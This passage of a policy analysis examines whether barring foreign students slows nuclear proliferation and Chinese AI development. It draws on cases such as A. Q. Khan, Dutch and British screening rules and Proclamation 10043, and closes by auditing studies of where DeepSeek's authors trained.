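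Khan also reportedly took home copied designs and suppliers' names, so not everything he contributed was tacit knowledge. But Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a weapon design in 1982, and judges that it did little to speed up the programme because Pakistani scientists still had to learn how to build from it. Khan later offered Libya a complete weapons programme, but Dennis cannot see who there could have run it.

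### Scientists who left or resisted

Training abroad can also draw scientists away from a weapons programme. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, criticises other scholars for assuming that a country gains whatever its partners give. A secret weapons project needs leading scientists to commit years of their lives to work that most of the world disapproves of, and foreign contacts give them alternatives.

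Hymans borrows a framework from the economist Albert Hirschman. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit), press it to change (voice) or stay and go along with it (loyalty). A scientist with colleagues and job prospects abroad can leave more easily. Being able to leave also makes the scientist's complaints more effective, because the government knows it may lose someone it cannot easily replace.

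Hymans's main case is Yugoslavia under its communist leader Josip Broz Tito. The country received generous nuclear assistance from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states when there were few controls. At least 15 Yugoslavs attended Argonne's institute between 1960 and 1965. Hymans finds that foreign ties made Yugoslavia's scientists more likely to resist or emigrate, and that their choices hastened the programme's collapse. This contradicts the usual view that such help should have brought the country closer to a bomb.

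Yugoslavia is a demanding test, because if foreign help reliably produced weapons, it should have done so there. But it is only one case, and South African scientists had similar opportunities to train abroad. Enough of them returned and stayed loyal for the country to build weapons. Hymans himself accepts that Atoms for Peace helped some countries while holding others back.

How people went abroad may explain part of the difference. GAO interviewed 36 foreigners doing nuclear research at three American laboratories, and they typically planned to become US citizens. IAEA fellows, however, were nominated by governments. Of the 23 whose later careers GAO could check, 18 had returned to their previous jobs, and 16 of them said their current work was related to their training. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a host country worried about proliferation should distinguish between people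 sent by a foreign government and people trying to emigrate.

A blanket ban on training abroad would have denied useful training to the scientists who later went home, and it would have removed a way for the others to emigrate. It would probably have slowed the weapons programme in a country with a high return rate, but in one like Yugoslavia it might have helped the government keep its best scientists.

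### Conflicting statistics

Statistical studies of civilian nuclear assistance have reached opposite conclusions, according to Hymans's summary of the earlier studies. Matthew Fuhrmann found that even routine cooperation had, on average, made proliferation more likely. Matthew Kroenig attributed this effect only to "sensitive" assistance, such as exporting technology that can produce weapons material.

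Philipp Bleek used hazard models, which estimate how a country's circumstances change its chance of taking a step, such as acquiring weapons, in a given year. His results supported neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig. In some of his models, countries that had received civilian assistance were less likely to acquire weapons, which Bleek suspected was due to a factor he had left out. Alexander Montgomery obtained a similar result but gave more weight to the possibility that assistance impedes weapons programmes, partly because suppliers often fail to pass on the tacit knowledge needed to use their technology.

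Using data on the IAEA's technical cooperation, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received help related to producing and handling nuclear fuel. This finding is closer to Kroenig's view that the type of assistance matters than to a case against all nuclear education.

Such studies can produce conflicting results even if training has no effect. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 countries face a serious military threat. Each of those 20 has a 40% chance of starting a weapons programme, and each of the other 80 has a 5% chance.

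| Who sends students abroad | Start a programme, among senders | Start a programme, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 15 threatened countries and 20 others | 7 of 35 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| 5 threatened countries and 40 others | 4 of 45 (9%) | 8 of 55 (15%) |

In the first row, threatened countries are eager for training, so training appears to cause proliferation. In the second, host countries refuse to train most of them, so training appears to prevent it. Researchers can try to correct for this bias by measuring the threats countries face, but governments often keep their interest in weapons secret.

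Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two of them can change a study's result. Most of these studies also combine training with reactors, fuel and technical advice, so they cannot isolate the effect of what the students learned.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues instead that small teams, trained mostly in their own countries and using modest workshops, have repeatedly built their own equipment for producing weapons material. In his view, restrictions on what countries could buy or learn abroad therefore failed to stop them from gaining this capability. If Kemp is right, most states with some industry could do the same, and the best hope of preventing proliferation is to influence whether they want nuclear weapons.

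The successful teams Kemp describes show that foreign help is not always necessary, though it may still save time. Iraq, by contrast, was unusually good at buying equipment abroad, but MacKenzie and Spinardi note that by its defeat in 1991 it had still not worked out how to produce fissile material or design a weapon.

### The Soviet scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills. The United States set up projects under its Cooperative Threat Reduction program to employ them in peaceful work. Carrigan describes grants for senior weapons scientists, efforts to open up Russia's closed nuclear cities, and partnerships with Western companies.

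The feared mass exodus of Soviet scientists to would-be nuclear states never happened, although Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all had programmes that could presumably have used experts. Many Soviet scientists emigrated to the West instead. However, Dennis, relying on an IAEA report from 2011 and later commentary, writes that Iran appears to have brought in one former Soviet weapons scientist, whom the American programmes had missed.

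It is hard to say how much credit the programmes deserve, because all the weapons scientists lived through the same collapse and no similar group was deliberately left out for comparison. Official reviews and academic studies found that the programmes had made slow progress even after 15 years, which suggests that many scientists stayed away from weapons work without such help. But a grant might have been decisive for a few people with especially dangerous knowledge.

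Carrigan thinks that governments focused on the wrong movement of people. They tried to stop Russian experts from leaving while Russia was training hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, as recently as 2003. If most nuclear programmes rely on nationals who return from abroad, these trainees deserved more attention than they received. Their number does not prove a military purpose, however, because reactor sellers normally train the people who will run the reactor. Carrigan proposes that states tell the IAEA who is training or working where, which would give inspectors better information without requiring a ban.

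### Material and choice

American officials mostly tried to control fissile material instead of people, reasoning that even well-trained specialists could not build a weapon without it. Inspectors can monitor material in a way they cannot monitor knowledge, because producing it requires specialised plants that they can visit and whose output they can measure.

After India's test in 1974, supplier countries agreed to export certain equipment and materials only under international safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since then. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that these controls made weapons programmes slower, riskier and more expensive.

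Robichaud nevertheless gives most of the credit to decisions by governments that could have built weapons and did not. Forecasts from the time support him. In 1979 GAO reported an official estimate that about 40 countries would have enough material for at least a few bombs by 1985. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Even if the estimate was much too high, far more countries could have built weapons than did.

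These governments had several reasons to hold back. The United States and the Soviet Union offered protection to allies that gave up nuclear ambitions and pressured those that did not. Sanctions and the risk of attack made a secret programme more dangerous. As more countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each could be more confident that its neighbours were not building weapons. Controls on material probably influenced some of these decisions too, because a government is less likely to want a weapon that will take 15 years and may fail.

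Limits on training could in principle have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but they were too late and too narrow to have much effect. By 1977 the United States was essentially excluding foreigners from the most sensitive research at its laboratories and required approval from Washington for any applicant from India or South Africa, but both countries had already sent people to Argonne and Oak Ridge for years. Later UN bans on teaching certain subjects to Iranians and North Koreans were stricter, but Iran and North Korea already had nuclear programmes.

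There is no good evidence that training controls stopped any country from building a nuclear weapon. If the limits had been coordinated and imposed earlier, they might have delayed South Africa or Pakistan by some years, particularly if they had covered work in laboratories and companies. Dennis argues that a delay can be valuable because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. But a delay would not have been enough without those measures, and the limits would have harmed many students from countries that never wanted a bomb.

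## Does barring foreign students slow the country they come from?

American limits on Chinese students came late, as did the UN's limits on teaching Iranians and North Koreans. China was already training many AI researchers of its own when the United States began turning away some Chinese graduate students in 2020.

Barring foreign students slows their home country only if enough of them would have returned with skills they could not have learned at universities there. Few of China's AI researchers fit that description today, so the American bar has probably slowed China little and may even have added to its workforce.

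### The UN's limits on teaching

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in *Resolution 1737*. Paragraph 17 asks all states to prevent "specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals", at home or by their own citizens abroad, in disciplines that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or to missiles that could carry a warhead. The paragraph begins with "calls upon", which lawyers usually read as a strong request, whereas many of the resolution's other measures begin with "decides", which binds every UN member. States still had to report within 60 days on what they had done about it. The Council did not list the disciplines, so each government had to choose its own.

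The Council lifted these sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered their return, citing Iran's violations of the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The Secretary-General's office then confirmed that every provision of resolution 1737 applied again from 27 September, according to *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) by AKP, Cambodia's state news agency. China and Russia deny that the three European countries had the legal standing to do this, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025). An Iranian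 whom a European university turns away could therefore apply in China or Russia, which do not accept that the limits are back in force.

The rule for North Koreans is stricter. Resolution 2270, from March 2016, begins its teaching clause with "decides" and names subjects, including advanced physics, aerospace engineering, and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". Eight months later the UN Security Council added materials science and several branches of engineering and made clear that the clause could also cover subjects not on the list. The aim was to keep North Koreans from learning to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flights, but a cautious university would probably apply the clause to a doctorate in machine learning too.

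Nobody publishes a count of the North Koreans whom universities have refused. The country tested its most powerful nuclear device in September 2017, 18 months after the resolution, which was too soon for a limit on new students to have had much effect. Enforcement has since weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

### The Dutch exclusion of Iranians

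The Netherlands applied the rule on Iran to everyone with Iranian nationality. According to the website Kernenergie in Nederland, it barred them from five nuclear sites, including the research reactors at Delft and Petten and the enrichment company URENCO, and from parts of master's courses at its technical universities. The Dutch had a particular reason to worry, since A. Q. Khan had worked for a URENCO subcontractor before he joined Pakistan's weapons programme.

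A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor, all of Iranian origin, sued the state together with a campaign group. In their press release, berthub.eu's *Gerechtshof*, they called the rule discriminatory, stigmatising and ineffective. In February 2010 the district court in The Hague found that the rule broke the ban on discrimination. The government had told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that resolution 1737 obliged it to prevent such teaching. But in April 2011 the appeal court held that the UN had never called for such an exclusion. The Supreme Court also ruled for the plaintiffs on 14 December 2012.

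Two months later the newspaper *Trouw* reported that some courses were still excluding Iranians. The education minister, Bussemaker (2013), answered that the cabinet was revising the rules. The new rules, published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2013), make no distinction by nationality. According to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, every researcher, doctoral student and master's student who wants highly specialised knowledge that could help Iran's nuclear programme must first obtain an exemption.

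A Dutch student with no link to Iran now needed permission to take a course that the government had previously closed only to Iranians. This treats people equally but creates far more paperwork, and officials still have to work out which applicants might help Iran. The plaintiffs had won the right to have the state judge them individually, but not the right to take the courses.

### Britain's certificate

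Britain has screened students by subject since 2007. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), most foreign postgraduates in certain subjects need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can apply for a visa. Applicants describe their research topic, funding and earlier work. The list of subjects for research degrees includes computer science and artificial intelligence. The scheme also discriminates by nationality by exempting citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other friendly countries.

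Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets foreign students in sensitive subjects, was created to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The government extended it to advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and to researchers as well as students in 2021. Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to Foreign Office figures that became public in 2023. The wider scope explains some of this increase, but the government had also grown warier of China. These totals do not separate AI from other subjects, and nobody tracked how many of the 1,104 enrolled in another country.

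### Proclamation 10043

The main American limit is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020. It denies student and exchange-visitor visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to any organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. Under that strategy, the Chinese government tries to turn civilian technology to military use. Ties include past or present study or employment at the organisation, funding from it, and research on its behalf. Undergraduates are exempt.

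Trump issued the proclamation under a power to suspend the entry of any class of foreigners. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Suspend Entry of Aliens Under 8 U.S.C. § 1182(f)* traces that power's wartime origins to a 1918 law. The proclamation has no end date, and President Biden kept it in force. Boston University was still advising Chinese applicants about it in August 2024, in *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US*.

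The government never defined "implements" or "supports", or said which subjects would contribute to the strategy. Those subjects could include any field of science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) assumes that the proclamation covers 11 civilian universities that the US Department of Commerce had placed under strict export controls. Seven of these, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have long worked closely with China's defence industry and send many graduates into it.

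Even a complete bar would have affected only a small share of these universities' graduates. In 2019 they had 86,109 graduates, of whom 8,779 continued their studies abroad. Zwetsloot and colleagues estimate that 2,847 of those went to the United States, or about 3% of all the graduates. For the four universities that did not publish the American share, they assumed it was similar to the share at the others. More than two-thirds of the graduates who went abroad had chosen another country before the proclamation.

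These figures leave out people who worked before applying. Zwetsloot and colleagues allow for them and suggest, in line with press reports at the time, that the proclamation might block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. That would be 16% to 27% of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American STEM graduate degrees each year. They have little confidence in the estimate.

Official counts are lower. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021, about 2% of the number they issued to Chinese students. That percentage understates the effect on the target group, because many of the issued visas went to undergraduates, whom the proclamation does not cover.

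Since then the government has published only a total for all proclamations that suspend entry. The US State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* puts it at 1,764 for temporary visas in 2022. The department recorded 1,209 in 2023 and 1,102 in 2024. The number under Proclamation 10043 cannot exceed these totals.

| Fiscal year | All proclamations suspending entry | Iranians studying energy or nuclear subjects | Espionage, sabotage or technology transfer |
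|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,764 | 107 | 351 |
| 2023 | 1,209 | 140 | 223 |
| 2024 | 1,102 | 80 | 136 |

The second column shows refusals under a 2012 law against training Iranians for careers in their country's energy or nuclear industries. No column shows AI researchers separately.

Refusal counts also leave out people who did not apply because they expected to be refused. The PIE News, which covers international education, describes a doctoral student who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return, and had to continue her course remotely. Others who hear of such a case may decide to study in Britain or Singapore. In its first months, the government also revoked more than 1,000 visas.

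Ordinary visa rules turn away far more people. According to the Cato Institute, the United States refused 36% of student visa applicants in 2023, about a quarter of a million people. Under American law, applicants must convince the consular officer that they intend to go home after their studies. This is the wrong test for non-proliferation, because it favors applicants with the strongest ties at home, who are also the most likely to take their training back.

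The choice of universities may matter more than the number of refusals. In Zwetsloot and colleagues' data, 5,624 Chinese citizens with a first degree from China earned an American doctorate in 2017, and only 546 of them came from the 11 institutions. Tsinghua and Peking, which supply many more of the leading AI researchers, are not on the list, although some Americans wanted to add them. If Zwetsloot and colleagues are right about the list, a Tsinghua graduate like Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, could still take a doctorate in Pittsburgh today.

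### American visas in 2025 and 2026

American policy became broader and less predictable in 2025. In May Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said his department would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in critical fields. A day earlier he had stopped the scheduling of new student-visa interviews while officials prepared stricter checks on applicants' social media (Fortune, 2025). Interviews resumed in June, at the height of the application season. Lei Fu, a civil engineer with a place to study in Montana, waited 12 days for his visa, missed classes and lost part of his stipend (Caixin Global, 2025).

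President Trump then promised 600,000 visas for Chinese students, more than twice the number enrolled at the time, and called the students essential to universities' finances, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Migration Policy Institute reports that foreign students of all nationalities contributed more than $43.8 billion to the American economy in 2023–24. A government that wants both this money and to keep technology from China has a reason to admit business students and refuse engineers, but its general checks delay both groups.

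Most Iranians can no longer get a visa. A proclamation from June 2025 suspended nearly all entry from Iran, and a second, published in the Federal Register as *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (2025), extended such restrictions to more countries in December. China is not on the list. Affected students already in the United States on valid visas can generally stay, but Stony Brook University's *Presidential Proclamation* warns that they may be unable to return if they leave the country.

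Work visas determine how many graduates can remain. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for skilled workers abroad, initially for one year. Graduates who moved from a student visa to an H-1B without leaving the United States were generally exempt. But the H-1B is temporary, and citizens of any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the green cards reserved for workers each year. Chinese and Indian graduates therefore wait longest. Making it hard for them to settle increases the share who return home after the United States has trained them.

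### Qian Xuesen

Both supporters and opponents of restrictions cite the case of Qian Xuesen. Qian left China for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he advised the American military on rockets. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship.

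In 1950 the US government accused Qian Xuesen of having been a communist and withdrew his security clearance. He decided to go to China, but officials seized his papers, detained him and then kept him from leaving for five years, while his knowledge of secret projects went out of date. They let him go in 1955, during talks with China over American prisoners. Dan Kimball, a former US Navy Secretary, called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the United States ever did. Qian soon became head of China's first missile research institute. China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970.

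Qian's part in these achievements is hard to separate from Soviet help. China's first ballistic missile was a copy of the Soviet R-2, and until 1960 the Soviet Union supplied sample missiles, drawings and engineers who taught their Chinese colleagues. Qian's biographer, Iris Chang, presents him mainly as an organiser who persuaded the leadership that the project was possible, planned the early work and taught younger engineers. His work may have saved years, but China had other scientists who could have led the programme.

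As a group, the scientists who returned from abroad were much harder to replace. In 1999 the Chinese government honoured 23 people for their work on the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Ten of them, including Qian, had studied in the United States, and most of the others had studied or worked in Europe. The list may favour scientists with prestigious foreign degrees. Still, Chinese universities awarded almost no doctorates in the 1930s and 1940s, so China could hardly have trained these scientists to the same standard at home if Western universities had refused them all.

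But if the United States had barred Qian as a student, it would also have lost his 15 years of work on its own rockets. It trained him and then drove him out when he wanted to stay, which is a different problem from the one a ban on foreign students would address.

### What happened to students and scientists

The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen by nearly 100,000 from its peak around 2020, according to Caixin Global. New enrolments by foreign students fell by 17% in autumn 2025, The Washington Times reports. Officials issued 46% fewer student visas to Chinese applicants and 60% fewer to Indians between May and August 2025 than in the same months of 2017, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026). The visa figures come from the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours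 lower immigration.

Bars on particular students do not explain all of this. The pandemic came between the two dates, and the pause in interviews fell within the months the think tank chose. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, adds that the State Department had fewer staff to process applications. Indian applicants, whom Proclamation 10043 does not cover, lost even more visas than Chinese applicants. The totals also include undergraduates and students of every subject, so they are weak evidence about the few who would have become AI researchers.

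*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about future scientists. It uses career histories to compare students with Chinese names to other students as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the ethnically Chinese students became about 16% less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became about 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. This was before Proclamation 10043, so a hostile atmosphere can apparently turn students away without a formal bar.

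Some established scientists left too. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked researchers of Chinese descent through the addresses on their papers. Their departures from the United States rose by about 75% after 2018, when the Department of Justice started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers stayed is compatible with this, because the rise started from a low base. If 2 in 100 used to leave each year, a 75% increase would bring the number to 3.5.

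Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began to cite American work less, but that their average productivity did not fall. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive. Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2012) studied 2,300 American science and engineering departments and found that foreign doctoral students contributed about as much to a department's research as American ones. A department that cannot fill a place left by a refused student therefore loses research. These studies cover science in general, and the effects in AI could be larger or smaller.

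China also expanded its own doctoral training. Its universities admitted about 105,000 doctoral students in 2019 and 153,000 in 2023, according to the education ministry. That increase of 48,000 in yearly intake is nearly ten times the highest estimate of how many students Proclamation 10043 blocks. The expansion covers all subjects and began long before 2020, so it was not a response to American visa restrictions. But it means a student who loses a place abroad is much more likely to find one at home than Qian's generation was.

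### The break-even point

A short calculation shows when a bar hurts the students' country. Suppose that a host country refuses 100 students. Without the bar, *r* of them would have trained abroad and then returned. With it, *h* of them train and work at home. If each returnee is worth 1 to the country and each home-trained researcher is worth *v*, the country would have gained *r* and now gains *h* × *v*. It loses only if

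*h* × *v* < *r*, which is the same as *v* < *r*/*h*.

In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, ten of 100 had gone to China. If 10 of 100 refused students would have returned (*r* = 10) and all 100 now work at home, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.10, so China loses only if a home-trained researcher is worth less than a tenth of a returnee. If 50 would have returned and only 80 now work at home, the threshold rises to 50/80, or about 0.63, and a moderate difference in the quality of training would be enough to make the country worse off.

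The table adds two cases. Its last column assumes that a home-trained researcher is worth 0.7 of a returnee, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Would have returned (*r*) | Now work at home (*h*) | Threshold (*r*/*h*) | Net effect on the country, in returnees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | +60 |
| 28 | 60 | 0.47 | +14 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.63 | +6 |
| 50 | 40 | 1.25 | −22 |

In the last row the threshold is above 1, so the country loses even if its own universities are as good as the foreign ones. Most of the students would have become researchers somewhere if they had not been barred, but only 40 do so at home. A small country with few doctoral places may well be in this position.

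The value of 10 for *r* comes from people who were already publishing in the United States, so it is probably too low for new students. The Economist's figure, which covers Chinese-educated authors who took graduate degrees abroad, suggests about 28. On the other hand, *v* compares the same person with two kinds of training, and much of a star researcher's value comes from talent she would also have had at home. Moonshot's success suggests that Yang is exceptional, but it is weak evidence that he needed a foreign doctorate.

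This calculation assumes that researchers' contributions add up and that a refused student takes a place at home that would otherwise be empty. If Tsinghua has a fixed number of doctoral places, the refused student may displace a slightly weaker one, and the country gains less than calculated. The calculation also ignores how long training takes. A country that wants a frontier model in two years will get no help from students who qualify in six.

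The students' country can gain from the bar if those refused study in a third country instead. In the last row, suppose that the other 60 students go to Britain or Canada and that half of them later return, worth as much as returnees from the original host. The students' country then gets 40 × 0.7 + 30 = 58, which is 8 more than the 50 it got before the bar, rather than 22 less. The host could prevent this only if other good universities also refused the students. The dispute over the Iranian sanctions suggests that it is hard to get even the permanent members of the Security Council to agree on whom to refuse.

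Omitting two effects may make a bar look less effective than it is. Emigrants who never return can still help their home country by working with former colleagues and telling them which ideas are worth trying, and a few may pass on secrets. A bar prevents both, so the home country loses something even when *r* is zero. But the host country loses everyone who would have stayed.

### Whom to screen

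The security argument for screening is strongest for small groups whose members are very likely to return and to do military work. An officer sent abroad by a military academy, for example, will almost certainly go back to it. If 95 of 100 such people would have returned and 70 can get comparable training at home, *r*/*h* is about 1.36, and refusing them does set their employer back. The Conference Board's *US Department of Education Increases Scrutiny of International Student Visas* reports that in 2025 a State Department spokesperson justified closer scrutiny of Chinese students by citing the theft of American research to strengthen China's military. A few people with access to a sensitive laboratory could be enough for such theft, so a high average stay rate does not refute this argument.

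Screening applicants by their old university is easy, but the university is a crude guide to their intentions. The Seven Sons also train civilian engineers, and a student from an unlisted university may have a contract with a defence company. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that even a narrow policy can miss many high-risk students and block many low-risk ones if officials choose poor criteria.

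Screening by subject more directly addresses the concern, which is what a student will learn. It works best for a field such as uranium enrichment, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most students don't need it. Machine learning is much harder to restrict this way, because a doctoral student who makes image models more efficient for medical scans may learn methods that also work in drones. Ninety-five per cent of the doctoral students that the 11 listed universities send to the United States are in STEM fields, so exempting harmless subjects spares very few of them if every STEM field counts as sensitive.

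Rules of either kind can also punish people for where they were born or for a choice they made at 18, and researchers whom no rule covers come under suspicion too. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Some Chinese engineers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had seized and searched their devices or those of friends or colleagues. This harms the host country if people who could have stayed decide to leave.

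Defenders of academic freedom object that such limits let officials decide who may study subjects that universities teach and publish openly. A refused student can still read most university AI research at home, but misses the tacit knowledge that comes from daily contact with a supervisor and a research group. Universities lose the freedom to choose students by merit, and a supervisor may avoid a promising applicant whose visa looks doubtful.

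The American Council on Education, which represents universities, believes that Proclamation 10043 affects only a small number of graduate students, but it wants the government to be more open about its decisions, according to The PIE News. Zwetsloot and colleagues expect the government to keep its exact criteria secret so that China cannot evade them. If the criteria are secret, a student wrongly linked to the military cannot find out what to correct, and an employer who wants to hide such a link can still learn a good deal about the criteria by watching who gets a visa.

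## Can a country reach the frontier with people it trained at home?

China has come close. In April 2026 DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, judged that its best model was three to six months behind the leading American models on reasoning. About half of DeepSeek's researchers seem never to have studied or worked abroad. China could probably have built a company like DeepSeek even if foreign universities had refused every Chinese applicant. But home-trained people are only part of the explanation. The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money, France has experienced founders and India has many researchers, yet none of them has a model as close to the frontier.

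### What the Hoover studies counted

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers. They used OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that groups the papers it attributes to one person into a profile, which shows the institutions that person listed and when. In June 2026 they published an update with the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford, that added two more DeepSeek papers.

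| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Recorded only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| With a US affiliation at any time | 49 | 80 |
| Key Team members recorded only in China | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The "Key Team" is the 31 people the researchers found on every paper. Three of them had no known affiliation in 2025. The 80 authors with a US affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

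Zegart and Johnston see two problems for the United States: American institutions train people who then leave, and China now trains many more who never come to the United States at all. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025) adds that export controls and spending on computing cannot fully solve either problem.

Of the 49 authors with a US affiliation in the first study, 31 had it for only one year and nine had it for five years or more. Most of the 31 had probably come as visitors or exchange students, so a limit on doctoral admissions would not have affected them.

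DeepSeek uses the term "author" broadly. Its V3 report lists 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance. The paper on R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, named only 18 of its 194 contributors as core contributors.

The update also lacks affiliations for 85 of the 356 authors, or 24%, compared with 10% a year earlier. The home-trained share would be 65% if all 85 had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. The higher figure is more plausible because the people without known affiliations in the first study had published very little and were probably junior staff.

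### Why 70.3% is not a return rate

The Hoover Institution studied contributors to a Chinese company's papers and found that 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China. Most Chinese researchers who stay abroad would never work on such papers, so the figure does not measure the share of those who go abroad and come back.

Suppose that 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States and 100 return. A company in China hires 40 of the 100 and writes papers with five of the 900 who stayed. Of the 45 authors with American experience, 40 (89%) are in China, so using the company's papers to estimate the return rate would give a figure far above the actual 10%. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with 100 people in the United States, and found that ten had gone to China.

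The 70.3% figure is surprisingly low. DeepSeek's offices are in China, so almost everyone who works there should have ended up in China. The other 30% may include outside collaborators and people who have left, but some of these records are probably wrong. For example, Zegart and Johnston name Ge Ruiqi, Wang Peiyi and Wang Bingxuan as researchers who stayed in the United States after training there. All three appear in the author list of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), with no mark showing they had left the company. Two of them belong to the Key Team.

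### People with the same name

Many Chinese names written with different characters are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so a catalogue can easily merge two people into one. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites an OpenAlex profile under the name Xiaohong Chen that lists 19,030 publications, which would require one person to publish more than a paper a day for 40 years.

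Researchers disagree about how common such errors are. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) tested its own method of telling authors apart. Every match was correct for names in Chinese characters, but about one in 20 was wrong for names in the Latin alphabet. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) checked 100 OpenAlex authors by hand and found that 96 had the right papers. But those authors had published at machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer authors there were Chinese. DeepSeek's lists consist almost entirely of Chinese names, and some give only initials. The first study traces one "B. Zhang" to the University of Southern California between 2007 and 2022, but that name could belong to thousands of people.

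Several of the careers in the first study look like mergers:

- Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, appears to have moved from China to the United States and back twice. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* describes him as a graduate of Zhejiang University, and his public biography has him going from there into finance in China.
- Guo Daya, a leading researcher on R1, appears to have worked at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom and at an American university. Tech Buzz China's *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026) labels him a returnee, but gives both of his degrees as from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, with the doctorate run jointly with Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.
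- Zhang Minghua appears to have spent more than ten years at Stony Brook University in New York, which has a professor of atmospheric science by that name.
- Yang Dejian has a record at a British branch of Pharmaron, a drug research company, and Li Jiashi has one at a pharmacy university in Tokyo.

At least 11 of the 65 American institutions in the study are hospitals, medical schools or drug companies. It is hard to believe that so many DeepSeek staff came from places like Boston Children's Hospital and Pfizer, even though some researchers move from medicine to AI.

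These errors could weaken the evidence that DeepSeek depends on a core of people with foreign experience. In the study, only 10 of the 31 Key Team members have purely Chinese records, a much smaller share than among the other authors. The Key Team includes Liang, Guo, Yang and Li, as well as Xie Zhenda, whose record includes an American optics society, and Dong Kai, whose record includes Bangladesh. If all six foreign records belong to other people, the home-trained number rises from 10 to 16, or 52%, and the difference almost disappears.

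The Key Team figures are also inconsistent over time. The number of members with purely Chinese records fell from 14 to 10 in a year, although working in Hangzhou would not give anyone a foreign background. The membership cannot have stayed the same. Anyone who wrote all seven papers must have written the first five, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not list Luo Fuli, one of the original 31, as an author. At most 30 of the original group can have written all seven, so the researchers must have changed how they counted.

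Other errors make authors look more home-trained than they are. OpenAlex sometimes splits one person's papers between two profiles, and an author's years in America may be in the profile nobody checked. Someone who took a master's degree in London but published nothing there would also appear never to have left China. The true home-trained share is probably still above 53.5%, because there are so many suspicious foreign records, but nobody has checked all 356 authors against their CVs.

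### Citations and engineering skill

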